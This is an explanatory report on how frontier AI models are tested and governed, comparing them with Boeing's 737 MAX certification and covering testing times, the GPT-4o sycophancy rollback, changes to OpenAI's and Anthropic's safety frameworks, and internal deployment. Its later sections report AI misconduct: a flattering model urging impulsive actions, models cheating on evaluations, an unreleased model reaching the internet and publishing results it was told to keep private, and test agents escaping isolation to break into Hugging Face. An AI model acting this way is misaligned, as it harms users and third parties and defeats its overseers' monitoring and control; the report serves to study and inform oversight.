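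The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. The next month Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must now check the underlying assumptions about human behaviour before it can delegate the safety assessment of a critical design feature. The act also bars companies from interfering with employees who do certification work for the FAA.

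Congress has already made an exception to one of the act's requirements. Under the act, new airliners would need a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. The 737 lacks one, and the FAA had exempted the original MAX from a similar standard because of the expense. Two further versions of the MAX were going to miss the deadline, so Congress exempted them too. In return, Boeing had to add another source of angle-of-attack data and retrofit it to MAX aircraft already in service. Legislators made this decision openly, knowing about the crashes, and the retrofit requirement improved the safety of the existing fleet.

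The FAA still delegates some certification work to manufacturers. In 2019 it took back from Boeing the issuing of airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft, and in September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue some of them again.

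## How long frontier AI models are tested before release

Boeing needed a certificate from the FAA before airlines could carry passengers in the 737 MAX. In the United States, a company that trains a frontier AI model needs no such certificate and decides for itself when to release it. Companies also choose whether to allow outside testing before release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

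The best-known figures suggest testing time has fallen steeply, but they don't all measure the same thing. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, spent about six months preparing GPT-4 for release in 2023, and by 2025 some testers reportedly had only days with its new models. Some later models also got more time than others.

### What testers do with the time

Developers first train a model on large amounts of text. They then fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller set of examples, so that it follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. Testers often start before this work ends, so they use checkpoints, which are saved versions of the unfinished model.

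In automated pre-release evaluations, a program puts questions to the model and scores the answers. In red-teaming, people look for ways to make the model cause harm, such as by helping to plan a cyberattack. Developers test their own models and also bring in outsiders. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside organisations run their own tests, review the company's methods, and supply experts who try the model on tasks from their field. These organisations include METR, a non-profit that measures how well models work without human help, and Apollo Research, which looks for signs of deception. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation do similar work for their governments.

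Much of the testing time goes into elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. A model that fails at a hacking task might succeed with clearer instructions, a tool for running code, or fine-tuning on similar tasks, so a hurried tester is likely to underestimate it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that longer access lets evaluators design tests for the particular model, fix errors in them and run them again. They add that longer access also takes up the developer's staff time and could interfere with release schedules.

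Rare failures take many attempts to find. By the 3/n rule, a tester who wants 95% confidence that a model misbehaves in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations needs 30,000 conversations without a failure. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week in spring 2025. If each had one conversation a week, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 50,000 failures a week. Yet according to Axios, outside testers often share a single connection with a usage cap and quickly reach that cap.

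Testers should ideally examine the version that users will get, but waiting for it may leave them little time. They can test an earlier version instead, but then they can't be sure that the results hold for the released one. If the release date is fixed, any delay in training reduces the time for testing.

### Six months for GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. The *GPT-4 System Card*, which describes the model's risks and how OpenAI tested for them, reports six months of safety research, risk assessment and revision, with help from more than 50 outside experts. OpenAI took this long partly because it feared that a race between developers would lower safety standards. A few weeks after the release, the company added in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that future models might need longer.

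The six months included development as well as testing. The experts found problems, OpenAI changed the model, and testing began again. OpenAI has also described the six months as time spent "iterating on post-training", which includes fine-tuning. Comparing this period with the days that a later tester had with a nearly finished model therefore exaggerates the decline in testing time.

Even the GPT-4 tests left gaps. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether early versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves and acquire resources without help, and found them ineffective at it. But the testers could not fine-tune the model and did not have access to the final version, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. The system card says that a reliable judgment would require further tests on that version. OpenAI staff red-teamed the launch version on 10 March,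 four days before its release, though they had already tested similar versions.

### One week for GPT-4o

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its safety tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into a single week. The tests were part of the company's new safety framework, its published rules on which safeguards a model needs. Three unnamed people said members of the safety team felt pressure to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders, according to the Sun Journal, which carried the story. Before testing began, the company had invited employees to a launch party.

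An unnamed representative of the team that ran the tests confirmed that they took place in a single week. He said this was long enough, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and the company was rethinking its approach. OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners", had held back some multimedia features for more safety work, and would allow more time in future. The one-week figure is better supported than most because both the critics and the company gave it.

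Outside red-teamers had access to versions of GPT-4o starting in early March, more than two months before its launch, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen that compiles public statements about testing time.

The team also prepared for the short week by rehearsing the tests and booking human evaluators in several cities. In April it agreed with OpenAI's leaders that if the results were alarming, the company would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. This was better than Phoenix's contingency plan, because OpenAI could meet its launch date without releasing the newest version. But the plan would work only if a week of testing was long enough to reveal a problem and the company's safety advisers recognised it in the limited time they had to analyse the results.

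Many OpenAI employees expected GPT-4o to pass its safety tests, but were dismayed that the company treated the testing as an afterthought. Their concern was reasonable even if GPT-4o was safe, because a company that gets used to fitting tests around a launch may do the same with a more dangerous model.

### Days for some testers, weeks for others

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models. The report cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One current tester called the approach "reckless" in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

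The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI had committed to specialised tests for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, but had reportedly run them only on older, less capable models. These tests can involve fine-tuning a model to see what it could then do. A former employee also criticised the practice of testing checkpoints instead of final models. Sources said OpenAI was hurrying to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

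OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Some testers had only days, but METR spent about three weeks on o3, one of the models OpenAI released that month. OpenAI's system card gives 15 days, which matches three weeks if the company counted working days. METR still considered the time short. It had tried the model only with simple supporting software and expected more effort to produce higher scores, according to Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

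The table shows some of the testing times that developers and outside testers have disclosed, compiled by miclchen. The Claude models are from Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Reported testing time or access |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about 1 week |
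| o3 | April 2025 | METR | about 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | under 1 week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The blog's author used an AI model to compile these figures and checked only some entries against the originals. Many developers never disclose how long outsiders had to test their models, so the list may not be typical. Some entries count days of access, while others count days of work.

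Even so, the testing times in the table do not decline steadily. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from about a week to three weeks during 2025, then fell to two weeks. UK AISI's time with Anthropic's most capable models fell from eight days to three working days between two releases about ten weeks apart.

Most of these periods are well below the minimum of 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommends for most serious risks and testing methods. Only METR's access to GPT-5 lasted about that long, and its active work took roughly 15 business days. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators were still getting days instead of weeks. That July, unnamed testers told Axios that their time had become much shorter, in some cases falling from weeks to days.

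### Model cards published after release

Developers usually publish a system card, or a shorter model card, when they release a model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without one and published a model card about three weeks later. Google had described the March version as experimental, although the public could already use it. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August. According to the Longterm Wiki, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a technical safety report.

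A developer may publish a card late because it has not written up its tests, even if it finished them on time and without rushing. In a survey for Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), xAI said that outside testers had finished before the model was in broad use inside the company. It also said that it had released the same version that went through the final round of evaluation, and that its longest period of outside access was more than five weeks. That would be longer than any in the table, but xAI did not name the testers, so outsiders can't easily check its answers.

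A model card is less useful when it is published late. Customers choose a model and build products on it in the first weeks after release, without knowing which tests the developer ran or what the results were. If the card then describes a serious weakness, switching to another model may be expensive.

### Why testing time is a weak measure

OpenAI's point about automation is plausible. If computers can run tests in an afternoon that once took a team a month, a developer can cut testing time without learning less. But automation mainly speeds up tests that already exist. Someone still has to work out what a new model might be able to do, design tests for it, and interpret surprising results.

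Better models also need harder tests. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a cybersecurity test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, he would have to compete with the Russian and North Korean governments to buy information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

The same amount of testing time can also produce very different evidence. METR spent about three weeks each on o3 and GPT-5, but its *Progress Report* (2025) describes the GPT-5 work as a big step forward. METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's written reasoning. The review revealed many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was probably not deliberately underperforming. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions also made METR more confident in its results. Better access and information probably mattered more here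 than extra days would have.

A short testing period can prevent an assessment entirely, which is a clearer loss than having two weeks for it instead of three. Apollo Research received a version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before release. According to miclchen, Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop.

Much of the evidence for rushed testing comes from people who did not give their names, perhaps for good reasons. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that testers have to stay on a company's "good side" because access is voluntary. OpenAI reviews and approves what its outside testers publish about unreleased models, to protect confidential information and check accuracy. It also offers to pay them, though never on condition of a particular result. These arrangements make public criticism risky,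 but anonymous criticism is hard to check and may come disproportionately from unhappy staff. A published record for each model would be more useful if it listed who tested which version, for how long, with what access, and what they did not have time to try.

### The update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please people. Besides flattering them, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Most of what is known about the failure comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

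The problem began in training, where OpenAI uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. For this update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also made changes involving the model's memory of users and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

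OpenAI then put the combined model through its usual review:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good, but none specifically measured sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users (an A/B test) | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some thought the behaviour felt "slightly off", and some worried about its tone and style |

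The company also ran safety tests that could block a release, but these mostly covered harm by malicious users. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but the launch process did not yet include that work.

OpenAI had favourable measurements of the update, but the experts were uneasy about it. The company released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

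The user trial had a weakness that more time would probably not have fixed. The company had trained the model partly on what users liked, then treated their approval as evidence that the model was good. People often like flattery, so a model that flatters can do well in both training and the trial. A larger trial of the same kind would have measured users' preferences more precisely without showing whether the answers were good for them.

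OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, already included an instruction not to be sycophantic. In weapons-testing terms, this was a requirement that should have prevented the problem, but OpenAI had not verified that the update met it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the update clearly had different goals from the ones OpenAI wanted.

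Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that a deadline caused the mistake. OpenAI may have left one out, since companies rarely publicise deadline pressure, but it describes a missing test and poor judgment about conflicting evidence. This case therefore does not prove that short testing causes failures.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

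OpenAI then changed its launch process. It said that problems with deception, reliability or personality could now block a release, even if the only evidence was an expert's impression and user trials looked good. It began adding tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers try some models before launch. It also promised to announce even small updates and describe their known limitations. It had not proactively announced this update because it expected the change to be subtle.

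In *Deployment corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams warned that small updates to released models could create risks if developers did not assess them first. They recommended that developers prepare in advance to restrict or withdraw a model.

The quick withdrawal shows that an AI model can be much easier to correct than an aircraft. OpenAI ran the model on its own servers and still had the previous version, so it could replace the faulty one for everyone in about a day. A developer could not do this with a model whose files it had published for anyone to download. Replacing the model also could not undo decisions that people had already made on the flattering version's advice.

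## How AI developers have changed their own safety requirements

OpenAI's GPT-4o update broke a rule against flattery that the company had written itself. Frontier AI developers also write their own safety frameworks, which cover much more dangerous behaviour, and they can change those frameworks while still building a model.

Since 2024, AI developers have both loosened and tightened their own safety requirements. Anthropic dropped a promise to stop work if its safeguards fell short. OpenAI imposed stricter controls on training after its AI agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

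### How a safety framework works

A framework lists the dangers a developer tracks and sets capability thresholds for each. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks whether AI can help with biological and chemical weapons, enable cyberattacks, or speed up AI research. A model reaches the "High" threshold for cyberattacks if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-protected target. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them.

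A model rated High needs safeguards before release, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring how people use it. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development, because someone could steal it or it could do damage on its own before any customer had access.

OpenAI tests each new frontier model and sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group advises on whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision, appoints the group's members and can decide without them. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Changes to OpenAI's safety framework go through the same process, so the person who decides whether a model meets a requirement can also change the requirement. The director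 of the US Missile Defense Agency had similar freedom to revise his goals.

Anthropic does a little more to separate applying its safety policy from changing it. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They can propose changes to the policy, but the board must approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors.

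METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that these policies tend to include both a commitment to halt development if dangerous capabilities emerge before safeguards are ready and a plan to update the policy. A developer that is about to break the commitment can therefore revise it through a policy update.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI (2023) called the first version of its framework a "living document". It issued the second version on 15 April 2025, the month it released o3. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, the new version allows OpenAI to "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires.

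OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI does not need anyone outside the company to agree with these judgments.

The reasoning behind the clause is that safeguards achieve less when attackers can easily get the same help elsewhere. This makes sense for misuse, since a hacker refused by one model can turn to another, but less so for a model that might act against its developer's wishes, because a rival's carelessness does not make OpenAI's model safer.

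Fortune reported that the clause was among the changes that drew criticism. One worry is that developers could use each other's lower standards to justify lowering their own. Two developers that both followed the clause could not do this indefinitely, because each would have to stay safer than the other. But one careless company that had made no such promise could lower the minimum for everyone else. OpenAI did not invoke the clause when it published its case for releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it classed as Critical.

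OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion in the 2025 version. It now tracks only capabilities that could cause "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It decided that persuasion did not fit its criteria and that its usage policies could deal with political manipulation. Critics objected that this made testing for disinformation optional. Although OpenAI gave a reason, removing the requirement was still a relaxation.

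Other changes were clarifications or improvements. OpenAI deleted the "low" and "medium" risk levels, which it said had played no part in its decisions. It also began assessing each safeguard separately, instead of rerunning the capability tests on the model with safeguards in place. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, welcomes the clearer structure and the new attention to misbehaving models inside the company. But it concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards do not specify how sure OpenAI must be that they work.

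### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and each level of capability required a matching level of protection. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level.

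Version 2.0, in October 2024, kept what the company called "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". But it changed several of the tests that would trigger those safeguards:

- A model's ability to copy itself and survive without help no longer led automatically to stricter safeguards. It became a "checkpoint" that would prompt more tests, because Anthropic now thought its original threshold was too low to justify them.
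- Anthropic doubled one of the maximum intervals between full assessments to six months. It said the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritise frequent tests.
- It added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research.
- It replaced tests chosen in advance with a requirement to show that a model was well short of each threshold.

The last change is hard to classify as stricter or looser, because it put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to release a model but let them choose the evidence later, when they might already know which tests the model would pass. Anthropic said it did this because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance, and because fixed tests could miss new dangers.

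### Stricter safeguards and a narrower standard

Anthropic first used its Level 3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. They included stronger protection against theft of the model and software that blocks requests for help with weapons. Anthropic had ruled out that earlier models would give dangerous help to people trying to make weapons, but it could not rule this out for Opus 4. It therefore applied the safeguards without having established that the model needed them.

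Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect eight days before the release. It narrowed the Level 3 security standard, which no longer required protection against some employees who already had access to the systems that process the model's files. Anthropic treated the change as a clarification of which insiders the standard covered, while critics saw it as lowering a requirement just before the company had to meet it.

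The critics have the better argument about the classification, since the new standard covered fewer potential thieves. The change may still have been sensible, because stopping a trusted engineer from stealing a model is very difficult, and admitting that a standard does not cover this is better than claiming protection that does not exist. But Anthropic could have admitted this without counting the standard as met, for example by releasing the model under a temporary, publicly explained exception.

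### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026, 19 days after it released Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on what rivals are doing. Most concern "highly capable" models. Anthropic currently counts a model as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

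| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no rival will soon catch up | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is no longer significant |
| It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has strong safety measures | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
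| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Rivals are close behind and at least one has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last row, which follows from the others, describes the situation that led Anthropic to change the policy. The company argued that if it stopped while careless rivals continued, those rivals would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence others. It acknowledged this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In a statement reported by Firstpost, it also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

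A developer that pauses alone could do little good, or even some harm. But almost every developer can make this argument, and if they all do, none will pause. Anthropic recognises this as a collective action problem and says the best solution is probably for outside bodies to judge every developer's case for safety. A unilateral promise could still have helped by giving rivals and governments a public example to match.

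The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some concluded such promises from any developer are worthless. Version 3.0 says the earlier policy applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Anthropic's defenders can reply that the company always said it would revise the policy, but making an unconditional promise conditional still relaxes it, even if the original promise was unwise.

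Anthropic offers more disclosure in return. It will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, which will also explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must approve the report. Anthropic must also acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

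These reports should make Anthropic's decisions easier to criticise, but they don't prevent a release. Not every new model gets a report, although Anthropic must publish a discussion of any model significantly more capable than those in the last one. The company has to get a full outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version of the report leaves out important information. It chooses the reviewers itself, under rules meant to exclude conflicts of interest.

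Another new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets goals for improving safeguards. Anthropic describes these as public goals rather than "hard commitments", but says it will try not to weaken them "simply because we are unable to achieve them". GAO had criticised the Missile Defense Agency for much the same practice. Anthropic had issued four further versions of the scaling policy by 8 July 2026, so outsiders will need to follow the changes closely.

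Google DeepMind linked its safeguards to rivals' behaviour a year before Anthropic did. Its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, published the month before the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro, warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. That September, Google DeepMind tightened the framework by adding a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion.

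### When a developer cannot rule out a danger

OpenAI also applied safeguards as a precaution in 2025, when its models began to show advanced abilities in biology, and did so again with Astra, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards.

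Requiring a developer to add safeguards whenever it cannot rule out a danger partly compensates for short testing times. A hurried or badly designed test then makes release harder, which gives the company a reason to test properly, whereas the same test would make release easier if safeguards were required only after the danger was proven. The requirement still depends on the developer's own judgment of when it has ruled something out.

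OpenAI's framework says that the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. With its Astra model, OpenAI paused some of the training and continued other work under stricter controls. It classed Astra as Critical on 1 September and released it two days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company's safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk by the time of the classification.

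Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on how one reads it. The framework applies the halt to models that have reached the threshold, and OpenAI had described its safeguards by the time it decided that Astra had reached it. But if the company could not rule out Critical capability in early August, a cautious reader would have expected all development to stop then. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached this level, but the company was still citing the 2025 version when one did.

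### New rules after the July 2026 incident

On 18 August 2026, 16 days before Astra's release, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise its Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* notes that much of the existing text dated from 2023.

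OpenAI already had some stricter rules in force. It had previously monitored the training and internal use it considered riskiest, but it now required monitoring whenever its more capable models used tools during reinforcement learning or testing. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was false, they were expected to pause the activity. The company estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

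By late September OpenAI was calling safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

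These rules may be better than the old ones, but outsiders will struggle to check them while they are spread across blog posts. OpenAI has also had to defend its arrangements for applying the framework. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Financial Times said OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team remains.

### Do requirements loosen as models approach them?

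The table classifies the main changes. A change is called a "relaxation" if the new rule demands less than the old one, whether or not the change was justified.

| Change | Timing | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic turns its self-copying threshold into a checkpoint | October 2024 | Relaxation, which Anthropic attributes to a better understanding of the threat |
| Anthropic adds a threshold for AI research | October 2024 | Tightening |
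| OpenAI adds the clause about rivals | Month of o3's release | Relaxation if used, though OpenAI presents it as a safeguard against a race to the bottom |
| OpenAI stops tracking persuasion | Month of o3's release | Relaxation, which OpenAI presents as clearer criteria |
| OpenAI deletes unused risk levels | Month of o3's release | Clarification |
| Anthropic narrows its security standard | 8 days before Claude Opus 4 | Disputed between clarification and relaxation |
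| Anthropic applies Level 3 safeguards without proof that they are needed | With Claude Opus 4 | Tightening in practice |
| Anthropic drops its unconditional promise to pause | 19 days after Claude Opus 4.6 | Relaxation |
| Anthropic introduces Risk Reports | 19 days after Claude Opus 4.6 | Tightening of disclosure |
| OpenAI extends monitoring and isolation | 16 days before Astra | Tightening |

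The dates are weak evidence that release pressure drove the changes, even though they look suspicious. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 about ten weeks apart. At that pace, a random date would fall, on average, about two and a half weeks from the nearest release, so a gap of 19 days is no closer than expected by chance. Developers also learn more about a danger as their models approach it, which gives them honest reasons to revise a threshold just as it becomes inconvenient.

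Anthropic removed its promise to pause because it thought the promise might soon require it to stop while its rivals continued. Most changes that tightened requirements added work or expense but let the company carry on. OpenAI's decisions in August 2026 are an important exception, because it held back some training, which it says put it at a competitive disadvantage. But it made those decisions after a serious incident, so they do not show that developers will accept such a disadvantage because of test results alone.

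The pressure to release AI systems before their performance is verified may grow. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that researchers and employees fear executives will choose profits over safety. OpenAI told her it had adopted requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even when this was costly.

The Phoenix case suggests that accountable people should cut a requirement only on good evidence and should tell those affected. Anthropic did best at telling people, since it published version 3.0 with its reasons. Its evidence was weaker because it rested mainly on a forecast of how rivals would behave.

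### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. These developers must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks by the time they release a new frontier model. The act does not specify which safeguards a model needs, so a developer can lawfully relax its framework if it explains the change.

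The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission can act against a dangerous model, including by asking the developer to withdraw it. Developers can follow the EU's code of practice to show that they comply. Under the code, they are expected to send regulators a report before they put a model on the market. They still set their own thresholds, but regulators can challenge those thresholds.

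New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. GovAI notes that the companies' voluntary frameworks were a foundation for all three laws, which helps explain why the laws rely so heavily on what developers write.

OpenAI and Anthropic both keep some of their legal commitments separate from their better-known frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, covers its duties under Californian and EU law, while the Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach and can go beyond those duties. Anthropic also uses separate compliance documents where the law differs from its scaling policy. This probably leaves both companies freer to change their voluntary rules, including those stricter than the law.

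OpenAI has since proposed common standards for the industry. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want companies to show that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They argue that shared rules would keep careful companies from falling behind, the problem Anthropic cited when it dropped its pledge. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

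OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.

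## Use of unreleased AI models and the pauses of 2026

An AI developer can start using a new model months before deciding whether to release it. The most serious AI incident of 2026 mainly involved a model that OpenAI never meant to release, and OpenAI stopped some of its training in response. Anthropic also paused some training, and each company withheld a model from the public. It is largely true that developers use models before their safeguards are ready and that they hold back when the evidence demands it, but most of the restraint came after something had gone wrong.

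### Why internal use resembles concurrency

Internal deployment means a developer's own use of a model it has not released. Developers use such models to write software, run experiments and monitor other models. Anthropic has said that Claude writes over 80% of the company's internal code, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried*. OpenAI has said that the share of its computing power used to write internal code grew a hundredfold in six months. Both figures probably include work by released models.

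Much of this work goes into building the next model while testers are still examining the current one. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* acknowledges that models in development may not have finished their safety training. In *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026), GovAI researcher Alan Chan said that models inside the companies have not necessarily had much safety testing.

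Suppose a company finishes training a model in March and starts using it at once, while its testers keep working until June. During those three months the model writes part of the software that will train its successor. In June the testers discover that, on hard tasks, the model sometimes writes code that only appears to work. The company must now find and recheck everything the model wrote, much as Lockheed had to repair F-35s it built before testing ended. The software may be harder to repair. Lockheed knew which aircraft had the weak part, but a subtle error in research code could have distorted experiments the company has already based decisions on.

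Internal use has some advantages over early production of aircraft. The staff know the model is unfinished, and the company can switch it off quickly. Using it also reveals faults that formal tests miss. But these advantages depend on staff noticing the faults and the damage staying inside the company. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, compared the risk to a new aircraft crashing during a test flight and hitting people who were not passengers.

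OpenAI withdrew an unreleased model from internal use after noticing that it had got onto the internet and published test results the company had told it to keep private. The model had made headlines in May 2026 for its mathematics. OpenAI improved the safeguards and then let staff use it again. No law required the withdrawal, and an employee said it slowed the company's own work. OpenAI told the public about the incident at least ten weeks after it happened, and two months after celebrating the model's mathematical results.

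### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model drove most of the attack, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

OpenAI had safeguards that might have prevented the attack, but it used them for customers and not in these tests. When it later ran a model with the instructions and supporting software that ChatGPT uses, the model's tendency to attack surrounding systems fell by a factor of up to 100 or more.

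There was a good reason to remove some of these protections, since testers need to measure how well a model can hack and cannot do so if it refuses. But this reason does not apply to monitoring, because a program can read a model's reasoning and alert staff without making the model less capable. OpenAI did not monitor these tests, although it already monitored many training runs and most of its internal coding agents.

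OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The version available in July would probably have done worse, because OpenAI has since improved its monitoring using lessons from the attack. Still, running even an imperfect monitor on these tests would almost certainly have cost less than the pauses that followed.

People at OpenAI also had several chances to stop the tests. The timeline below combines OpenAI's account with Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and details from Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

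| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and saw agents reach the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided that the test could continue |
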